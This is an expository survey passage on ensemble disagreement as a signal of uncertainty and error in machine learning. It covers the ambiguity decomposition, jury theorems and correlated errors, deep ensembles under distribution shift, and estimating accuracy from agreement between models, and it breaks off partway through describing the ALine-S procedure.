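# Ensemble disagreement as an uncertainty signal in machine learning and its blind spots

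## How disagreement between models relates to error

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, whose answers to the same input people combine or compare. Researchers first built ensembles of neural networks to improve predictions, since the average of several predictions is usually more accurate than a typical single one. Disagreement is how far apart the members' answers to the same input are. When members give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and people can detect this without knowing which answer is right. Disagreement is therefore an easily measured warning sign when correct answers are expensive, arrive late or do not exist in usable form.

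Disagreement fails as a warning when there is a shared error, a mistake that most or all ensemble members make on the same input. This raises the question of what people can learn from agreement or disagreement between models when nobody knows the correct answers. The question matters for AI-run reflection, in which AI systems reason on people's behalf about what is good or what to do, because some proposals would have people trust the results where different AIs agree. Nobody can check those results against known answers, so people would have to rely heavily on the agreement itself.

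Logic alone reveals a little about how disagreement relates to error. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, notes that two experts who differ on a test cannot both have a perfect score, while two who agree on every item could have any score from full marks to zero. Counting adds some further constraints. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compares 25 pairs of model outputs and calls three of the pairs ties. If the true number of ties is eight, GPT-4 has missed at least five, whatever the outputs were about. But this bound depends on knowing the true number of ties, and another expert brought in to check the graders would also need checking. Any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about how the members' mistakes relate to one another.

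People tend to want a warning of error most under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it learned from. For example, a classifier that learned from sharp photographs may receive foggy ones. Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they come true, so it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Models can be calibrated on familiar data and lose this calibration under shift. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. This is why there is interest in a signal that does not rely on one model's own confidence.

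### Numerical predictions and their spread

The basic result for numerical predictions comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let y be the true value, v₁ to vₖ the predictions of k members, and m the average of those predictions. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

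vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − m)² + 2(vᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains, after moving one term across, is the ambiguity decomposition:

(m − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call "ambiguity". This identity holds exactly for every input, however the members were produced. Of its three terms, only the variance can be computed without knowing the true value y.

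Suppose the true value is 10 and the five members of an ensemble predict 12.8, 12.9, 13.0, 13.1 and 13.2. Their average is 13 and their variance is 0.02. The members' average squared error is 9.02, and subtracting the variance gives the ensemble's squared error, which is 9. On a second input with the same true value, the members predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Their variance and average squared error are both 8, so the ensemble's error is 0. Someone who forwards high-disagreement inputs to a human expert would forward the second input, which the ensemble got exactly right, and keep the ensemble's prediction for the first, which was off by 3.

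Adding 3 to every prediction moves the average by 3 but leaves the spread unchanged. Any part of the error that all members share therefore does not affect their disagreement, however large it is. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise note that a strongly biased ensemble will have small ambiguity, their term for this spread, because the networks compute very similar functions and so agree even on inputs far from their training data.

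The members' average squared error is always at least as large as their spread, because the squared error of their mean cannot be negative. High disagreement therefore guarantees that the members are doing badly on average, even if their mistakes cancel, as they do for the predictions from 6 to 14. When disagreement is low, their average error may be small or large.

Estimating error from disagreement requires assumptions about the members' errors. If the errors of the k members are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the expected spread of their answers around the average is s²(k − 1)/k, and the expected squared error of the average is s²/k. Dividing the spread by k − 1 therefore gives an estimate of the squared error. If the members also share a bias b, the expected squared error rises to b² + s²/k, but the expected spread stays the same. Disagreement is therefore a good guide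 to error when s²/k is large compared with b², and a poor one when b² dominates. The members' answers alone do not show which case applies.

In Krogh and Vedelsby's experiments, most of the error evidently came from mistakes that differed between networks. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 random examples and found a fairly strong but imperfect correlation between error and ambiguity, their measure of disagreement. They also used ambiguity to choose training data, starting from a single example, then repeatedly drawing 800 random inputs and adding the one on which the networks disagreed most. These networks generalised significantly better than networks trained on random examples, and their results varied less from run to run. A function of one variable suits the method, since the networks' errors there probably come mostly from gaps in the data, which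 each network fills differently.

The identity also holds for yes/no forecasts if the predictions are probabilities and y is 1 or 0. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to other measures of error, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models answering 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. Most of the models made highly correlated forecasts. In the best team of five forecasts, the hardest model to replace was Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on the tournament's scale, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace it. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and consider the ranking of these effects more reliable than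 their sizes. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, more diversity is certain to help only if the members' accuracy stays fixed, and a member can also add to the spread by being worse.

### Class probabilities and entropy

A classifier usually outputs a probability p for each possible class. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the classes, is the standard measure of how undecided that output is. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain prediction has 0.

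The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction represents total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. Researchers usually interpret the difference between the two as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model of the data is right. This difference is a mutual information, which measures how much the uncertainty about the answer would shrink if one knew which member to use.

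Take two members that estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour.

| Member A | Member B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Two members that both predict 0.5 have the same average as two that predict 0.9 and 0.1, but the difference term distinguishes the two cases. If both predict 0.5, they agree that the scan is ambiguous and another label may improve them little, whereas predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 conflict, and a label would show which is wrong. The term is therefore popular for choosing what to label next and for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

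The pair of predictions at 0.9 and 0.9 illustrates the same problem for entropy as the predictions near 13. If the scan shows no tumour, both members are confidently wrong, yet the measure that is supposed to capture their ignorance is exactly zero.

The measure itself has also drawn objections. Members at 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite diagnoses, yet the difference is only 0.03, because each is nearly undecided. Wimmer and colleagues pointed out this kind of underestimate and other odd properties in 2023. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), they showed that the term does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and Tomov and colleagues found in 2025 that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain a fair amount of real randomness. Changing the formula does not remove the blind spot, because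 any measure of disagreement must be zero when the members agree. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), which studies networks that differ mainly in their random starting point, splits a quadratic measure of uncertainty in the same way, into the variance between members plus their average uncertainty. In the examples above, the variance is 0.32 for members at 0.9 and 0.1, 0.02 for 0.6 and 0.4, and again zero for 0.9 and 0.9.

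### Majority votes and the effective number of voters

When ensemble members each choose an answer, the classic argument for trusting their agreement is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem covers a majority vote among an odd number of voters on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25.

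The theorem also requires a correct answer that is independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this requirement as controversial for moral judgments, but adds that it does not depend on moral realism, because a standard that a society constructed before voting would satisfy it.

Independence is the condition that fails most often, and it can fail even if the voters never meet. Voters who see the same evidence, or who learned the same concepts and methods, cast correlated votes because those votes have common causes. Suppose the evidence points to the correct answer in 80% of cases, and each voter follows the evidence 80% of the time. A single voter is then right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of a very large crowd almost always follows the evidence, so it is right 80% of the time, and adding voters cannot improve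 on that. The vote splits about 80 to 20 whether the crowd is right or wrong, so the degree of disagreement carries no information about error.

Copying has a similar effect. In a standard model, each voter copies an outside "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. Copying half the time therefore gives a correlation of 0.25, but a much lower correlation can keep a large crowd's majority from being almost certainly right. If voters judging alone are right 65% of the time, then when the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls below one half once the copying probability passes 0.23, because only voters who don't copy can be right. This threshold corresponds to a correlation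 of just over 0.05. Above it, the majority of a large crowd will nearly always be wrong when the leader is wrong.

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of votes. Error correlation, r, measures how much more often two members fail on the same inputs than they would if their failures were independent; it is 0 for independent failures and 1 for members that always fail together. If k votes each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

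n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If k voters have an error correlation of r, they count for k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.4, nine voters count for about 2.1 votes and a hundred for just under 2.5. Adding more voters never raises the total above 2.5, because the formula approaches 1/r as k grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found such upper limits to be "remarkably low" for dependent sources in general. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and estimates that a panel of nine AI judges counts for about 2.2 votes.

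The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated, or uses the average of their correlations. It also needs graded answers, because r describes the models' errors, not their agreement. Two models that give the same answer to 95% of questions may simply both be right. The effective number of votes must therefore be measured on questions with known answers, and it may not hold for the rest.

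The average correlation between models' errors does not determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models answer 100 yes/no questions, each model gets 20 wrong, and each pair has 10 wrong answers in common. The correlation is then r = 0.375 for every pair, which gives 1.7 effective votes. If every pair shares the same 10 errors, all three models fail together on those 10 questions, and on 30 others one model errs and the other two outvote it. Disagreement then appears only where the majority is right, so it flags none of the majority's errors. If each pair shares a different 10 errors, the three models never fail together, and they disagree on exactly the 30 questions where the majority is wrong. Each model's accuracy, the correlations and the number of effective votes are the same in both cases.

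Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point for three or more models and measures how much it matters. All 67 language models in that study missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so neither a vote nor a rule for picking one model's answer could be right on those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts a rate of about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, so the interval around the observed rate is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even its lower end is above the prediction.

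*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways an entire ensemble can fail. The members may all give different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement still exposes the failure, or they may all give the same wrong answer, in which case there is no disagreement to expose it. Members that all fail on a yes/no question must agree, because it has only one wrong answer, whereas an open-ended mathematics problem has many.

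## Networks that differ only in their random starting point

The simplest way to make an ensemble is to train the same neural network several times. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each reducing the error on a small batch of examples. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training from five seeds therefore produces five different networks from the same data and design. Researchers call such a set a deep ensemble.

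Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a method for estimating uncertainty:

1. Choose one network design and a training objective that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.
2. Make several copies, five by default, and give each its own random initial weights.
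3. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. For a new input, average the probabilities that the trained networks predict.

If the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the stated margin of error. The original method also included optional training on slightly altered examples, which helped only on some datasets.

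Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a different random sample of the data. A sample as large as the full dataset, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such samples made their networks worse. They therefore trained every member on all the data and relied on the random seed alone to make the members differ. This improves each network, but it also exposes every member to the same faulty examples and the same gaps in the data.

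On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. In another experiment, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits were tested on images of letters, for which no digit is a correct answer. Adding networks to the ensemble made its average prediction on the letters less certain. The main rival method, Monte Carlo dropout, produces varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it. It remained confident about some of the letters.

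### Why different seeds lead to different predictions

Ensemble members that differ only in their starting point can disagree because training takes them to different solutions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigated why this happens. Training error, as a function of the weights, is like a landscape in which training moves downhill. For neural networks this landscape has many low places, and different starting points lead to different ones.

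Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They measured how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Snapshots of one network from different points in its training mostly agreed with each other, while networks from different seeds disagreed much more. The error rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two networks from different seeds. It stays low along some curved paths, but the predictions change along the way, so networks with the same error can still give different answers.

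This helps explain why deep ensembles often outperformed methods with a better theoretical basis. Bayesian methods aim to weigh every possible setting of a network's parameters by how well it fits the data and some prior assumptions. This takes too much computation for large networks, so common approximations sample parameters around a single solution. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then showed them photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the dataset's ten categories. Their measure of disagreement was 0.384 between independently trained networks, 0.153 between snapshots of one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for various ways of sampling around one solution.

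The seed controls the initial weights and the order of the examples, and the initial weights contributed more to disagreement. But neither makes the members' errors independent. If two networks each classify 90% of images correctly into ten categories and their errors are independent, they should give different labels to about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues derived this limit for any accuracy and found that networks from different seeds disagree less than the limit, so some of their errors are shared.

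### Deep ensembles on shifted data

The comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) did the most to establish deep ensembles as a standard method. They trained networks on images, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on advertisements, then tested them on increasingly shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also rotated or displaced handwritten digits, tested the text classifier on topics it had never seen, and randomly replaced values in the advertising data.

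They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods. One was temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on data similar to its training data. Another was variational inference, a Bayesian approximation that learns a probability distribution for each weight. They also tested dropout, as well as versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only the network's last layer.

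The table shows the calibration error of four of these methods in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. The median and upper quartile are calculated across all the distorted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
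| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage was largest under strong distortion. Five networks were enough to get most of the gain. But variational inference did better on shifted digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on some measures when the advertising data were badly corrupted.

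Every method's uncertainty estimates also became worse as the shift grew. In a test of bacterial DNA classifiers on a mixture of ten familiar classes and 60 unfamiliar ones, ensembles again did best, but they were right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which they gave at least 90% confidence. Deep ensembles were therefore the best available method in 2019, but their confidence was still unreliable on unfamiliar data.

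### Whether disagreement adds information

Ovadia and colleagues evaluated the ensemble's average prediction. An average can be better calibrated than a single network's prediction even if the spread around it adds no information, so their results don't show whether disagreement is informative in itself. Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 five-network ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

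The members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as earlier work had found. But each network is also less certain about shifted images, and networks that are individually uncertain tend to disagree. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. Disagreement was then almost the same on both, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. So when the networks are individually as confident about an unfamiliar image as about a familiar one, they disagree no more about it, on average.

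This is a problem for the view that disagreement measures ignorance separately from randomness in the data. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference, in a case simple enough to compute, does give a larger spread on shifted data than on familiar data with the same level of noise. But they tested whether disagreement distinguishes shifted data from familiar data, and it could still help find individual errors within either.

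They also asked whether a single larger network could do what an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had nearly the same overall score on CIFAR-10. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. The improvements from two equally good ensembles are about as similar, so ensembling mostly fixes the same mistakes as enlarging the network.

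Ensembles also do better on shifted data only because they are more accurate in general. A network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data quite well, and Abe and colleagues measured this relationship using 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, so a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data would be expected to do equally well on shifted data. Ensembles that combined different network designs had no additional robustness either.

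Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite in 2019, when doubling the width of their single networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong shifts. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger networks that performed as well as the ensembles, and Ovadia's widened networks evidently did not. A larger network may or may not bring the benefits of an ensemble, but when it performs as well as one, the ensemble seems to have no special advantage in estimating uncertainty.

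Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, since an equally good single network can be hard to find. But they call it dangerous to assume that ensemble diversity is a reliable measure of uncertainty when the correct answers are unavailable. Their results cover large neural networks and may not apply to ensembles of simpler models, such as decision trees.

### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

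If one large network behaves like an ensemble of small ones, several large networks should behave like several ensembles. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) examined how this affects disagreement by regrouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into 12 pairs, eight groups of three, and so on up to two groups of 12, with each group's average prediction treated as a single ensemble member. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became somewhat less useful for telling these photographs from familiar images.

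Averaging causes this. If networks from different seeds vary independently around some typical prediction, the average of 12 networks has only a twelfth of the variance of a single network. With very large groups, every average would nearly equal the typical prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. The 24 networks still differ within each group, but comparing the groups' averages cannot detect those differences.

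Kirsch proposes that something similar happens inside wide networks, because they average over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten networks that recognise digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy stayed about the same. This happened on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. These disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch notes that this result fits the hypothesis but does not prove that internal averaging causes the decline.

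Disagreement can fall without becoming a less useful signal. In the digit experiment, disagreement distinguished digits from clothing slightly better in wider networks, even though all the values were lower. But Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch reproduced, found that the signal clearly deteriorated with CIFAR-10. In either case, the same amount of disagreement means different things for networks of different sizes. A threshold chosen for small networks to decide which inputs go to a human expert could let through many more errors with large ones. Kirsch's evidence comes mainly from small networks and image classifiers, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in large language models.

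The design of a network can reduce disagreement even at ordinary sizes. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied graph neural networks that repeatedly combine information about each node with information about its neighbours. Such networks are used for data that consist of nodes and links, such as molecules or roads. The researchers trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and measured how much more probability the ensembles gave to the true answers than a single network did. For classification, the gain was below 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image recognition. For predicting numbers, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave practically the same results.

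Even these small gains came mostly from more accurate average predictions. For three of the datasets, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member, which removes disagreement from the uncertainty estimate. On two of the three, this did about as well as the full ensemble. On another dataset, of traffic speeds in a road network, the ensemble was so overconfident that its probabilities scored worse than a forecast that used the same average speed and margin of error for every road.

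The members computed nearly the same function even though their weights differed. If their weights had been the same, averaging them into one network should have given a network at least as good as a single member, but the result was generally worse. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Fort and colleagues had shown that different seeds can lead to different functions, but in these graph networks they led to nearly the same one.

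Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. All members fit the labels of the training nodes, so they agree there. Combining information from neighbours also makes each member's predictions change little from one node to the next, so the members cannot move far apart between training nodes. If they fit the training labels exactly, their total variance over all nodes is at most

(ρ − E) / λ

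Here ρ is a limit on how much the members' predictions differ between neighbouring nodes on average, and E is the smallest such difference compatible with the training labels. λ is larger when the graph connects the other nodes well to the training nodes. The members thus agree because their shared design favours similar predictions for neighbours, and they would agree even where neighbours are very different. However, the bound does not account for the training process, and it cannot fully explain the traffic data, where a Bayesian network of the same family did much better than the ensemble.

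### Two theorems about ensemble disagreement

These experiments leave open whether disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty even approximately. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that it does not in two opposite situations. In one, disagreement disappears while the uncertainty remains, and in the other, the amount of disagreement depends on the training setup.

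Young's simplest example has an input X that is either 0 or 1. All the training data have X = 0, where each label is a fair coin flip. At X = 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The task is to predict the label at X = 1. More data at X = 0 would not help, but a single example at X = 1 would reveal the answer. The uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label perfectly.

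In an ideal ensemble, half the members would predict 0 and half would predict 1, and their disagreement would reflect this ignorance. But the best prediction for any single network is 50%, so if training succeeds, every member predicts 50% and the disagreement is zero, just as it would be if the label at X = 1 were a coin flip too.

The first theorem makes this precise for networks that learn from many simulated problems, each with its own hidden bit. It assumes that the networks can represent the best possible prediction, that no other prediction does equally well on the training objective, and that training from any seed approaches it. The disagreement measure must be bounded, continuous, and zero when all predictions are identical. Disagreement then tends to zero as training continues, while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

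Young tested this with eight small networks on a version of the example in which the label at X = 1 matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. The networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats early in training and later fell to 0.00035.

The second theorem covers the opposite situation, in which many solutions fit the training data perfectly. It applies to linear models with more weights than examples and no noise in the labels. Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose its only training example has x₂ = 0. Training then determines w₁ but never changes w₂. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, each ensemble member outputs its random initial value of w₂.

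If the initial weights have variance α², the members' predictions for this input also have variance α², whatever the true weights are. If the true weights come from a distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the correct variance is τ², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. With initial weights of about 0.1 and true weights of about 1, it is 100 times too small. In Young's experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the general formula predicted the variance of 256-member ensembles with a median error of 1.9%.

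Most real ensembles fall between the two extremes, as Young acknowledges, because training is finite and people tune its settings. The theorems show that there is no general guarantee that disagreement matches epistemic uncertainty, but they do not show how far off it is in a typical application.

Under the second theorem, ensembles can also still rank inputs by uncertainty. In the linear model, the ensemble's variance differs from the correct variance by the same factor for every input, so the ranking is correct. That is enough to decide which inputs to send to a human expert first. The hidden-bit example has no such ranking, but the average prediction of 50% still correctly indicates uncertainty, though users can't learn from it that one example from elsewhere would settle the question.

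Another answer is to change the training. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a method by Pearce and colleagues that pulls each member towards its own random draw from a prior, a distribution expressing what people assume before seeing the data. The members then approximate samples from the correct Bayesian distribution. In the two-weight example, this amounts to setting α equal to τ. Young accepts that this can work but notes that people do not usually train ensembles this way. The method also needs a good prior, because where the data give no information, the members' disagreement reflects their shared prior and will be too small if whoever chose it was overconfident.

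### Errors that every seed shares

The networks in a deep ensemble differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. Their disagreement can therefore reveal mistakes that depend on chance in training, including those that arise when the data allow several solutions and different starting points lead to different ones. But all the networks have the same examples, labels, design and training objective. If annotators consistently gave one breed of dog the wrong name, every network learns that name, and adding networks with new seeds only makes the ensemble more confident in it.

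Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on letters. The ensemble's members disagreed most on letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a handwritten 1. All of them had learned what a 1 looks like from the same images, which included no letters.

Heavy distortion can have the same effect. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, trained networks to estimate properties of indoor scenes, such as depth, from photographs. When they added strong noise to the photographs, a deep ensemble's predictions became much worse, but the spread between its members did not rise to match. They then gave each member a different version of the photograph, such as only its edges or a greyscale copy, so that one kind of distortion would not affect all members equally. The combined predictions were more accurate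 under distortion than those of a deep ensemble, though part of the improvement came from also using distorted images to teach each network when to be uncertain. Even these members learned from the same scenes and labels, so any error in the labels would still affect all of them.

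## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from how often models agree

Besides flagging individual inputs, disagreement can help people estimate a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. For example, a hospital that buys a classifier developed elsewhere would like to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own scans before paying specialists to label them.

In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of models on separate datasets of the same size and found that the two models disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. The two rates could have differed, because models that each err on 10% of inputs could disagree on anything from 0%, if their mistakes are identical, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the rates nearly match even when both networks are trained on the same data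 and differ only in their random seed. The table shows their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks share their training data, disagreement is about a tenth lower than the error, so it slightly overestimates their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues saw much the same on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Disagreement even tracked the small changes in error from altering a network's width, depth or batch size.

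The match between the disagreement rate and the error rate implies that the models share many of their mistakes. With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each errs on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%, both must be wrong on 5%. Comparing them therefore misses half of each model's mistakes, and the estimate is right only because the mistakes each model makes alone, on 5% of inputs, add up to 10%.

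### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs where disagreement exceeds error and many where it falls short, and these differences cancel out over the dataset. This rules out the explanation that every network gets the easy inputs right and guesses on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on every input.

Jiang and colleagues trace the cancellation to calibration. They treat a large number of training runs as an ensemble whose probability for a class is the share of runs that predict it. For two classes, 0 and 1, take all the inputs for which a share q of the runs predicts class 1:

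1. Two runs drawn at random disagree if the first predicts 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The probability of this is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these inputs really belongs to class 1. A random run gets such an input wrong with probability 1 − q.
3. The remaining share, 1 − q, belongs to class 0, and a random run gets such an input wrong with probability q.
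4. The expected error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole dataset. On inputs where 80% of runs predict class 1, both rates are 32%. The error rate is for one run picked at random; a majority vote would be wrong on only 20% of these inputs. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes and show that the expected gap between the two rates is never larger than a suitable measure of calibration error.

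Without calibration, the equality can fail completely. Suppose every run predicts class 1 for a group of inputs, and half of them belong to class 0. Disagreement is then 0 and the error is 50%. More generally, if a share q of the runs predicts class 1 but a share p of the inputs belongs to it, the error minus the disagreement is

(q − p)(2q − 1)

The first factor is miscalibration and the second is how lopsided the vote is. When the runs split evenly, the second factor is zero and disagreement gives the correct error rate whatever the labels are, since half the runs must be wrong on each input. The same miscalibration distorts the estimate most where all the runs agree.

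### The objection that calibration is what is in doubt

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular. Calibration has to hold on the unlabelled data, but checking it requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the objection, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption on familiar data.

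Kirsch and Gal also give a much shorter proof of the equality. In their version, the disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if the true labels followed its vote shares. The rate therefore reflects the ensemble's confidence, and calibration is the assumption that this confidence is accurate.

To test the assumption, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories. They started with the inputs on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. Three measures of calibration error all rose as they added these inputs, on both datasets, and calibration was much worse on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest on unfamiliar data and on inputs where the networks disagree, the cases where people would most want an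 estimate.

The estimate remained more reliable than the guarantee. In the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as calibration got worse, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Calibration theory does not explain this. Jiang and colleagues also found that the equality holds under some shifts. They trained networks on one style of image from PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the error and disagreement rates were close except when the style changed from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs, and identifying these exceptions required labels.

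### Agreement-on-the-line

A later method does not need agreement to equal accuracy. It builds on a pattern that Miller and colleagues described in 2021, in which many models' accuracy on shifted data, plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, often falls close to a straight line. The line can be used to predict a similar model's accuracy on the shifted data, but drawing it requires labels for that data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead plotted how often pairs of neural networks agree on both kinds of data, which requires no labels, and found that these points usually fall close to the same line.

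Both axes use the probit scale, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The accuracy line is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

and the agreement line has nearly the same a and b. The simpler of two procedures that Baek and colleagues derive from this, ALine-S, has four steps:

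1. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar data, for which labels exist.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
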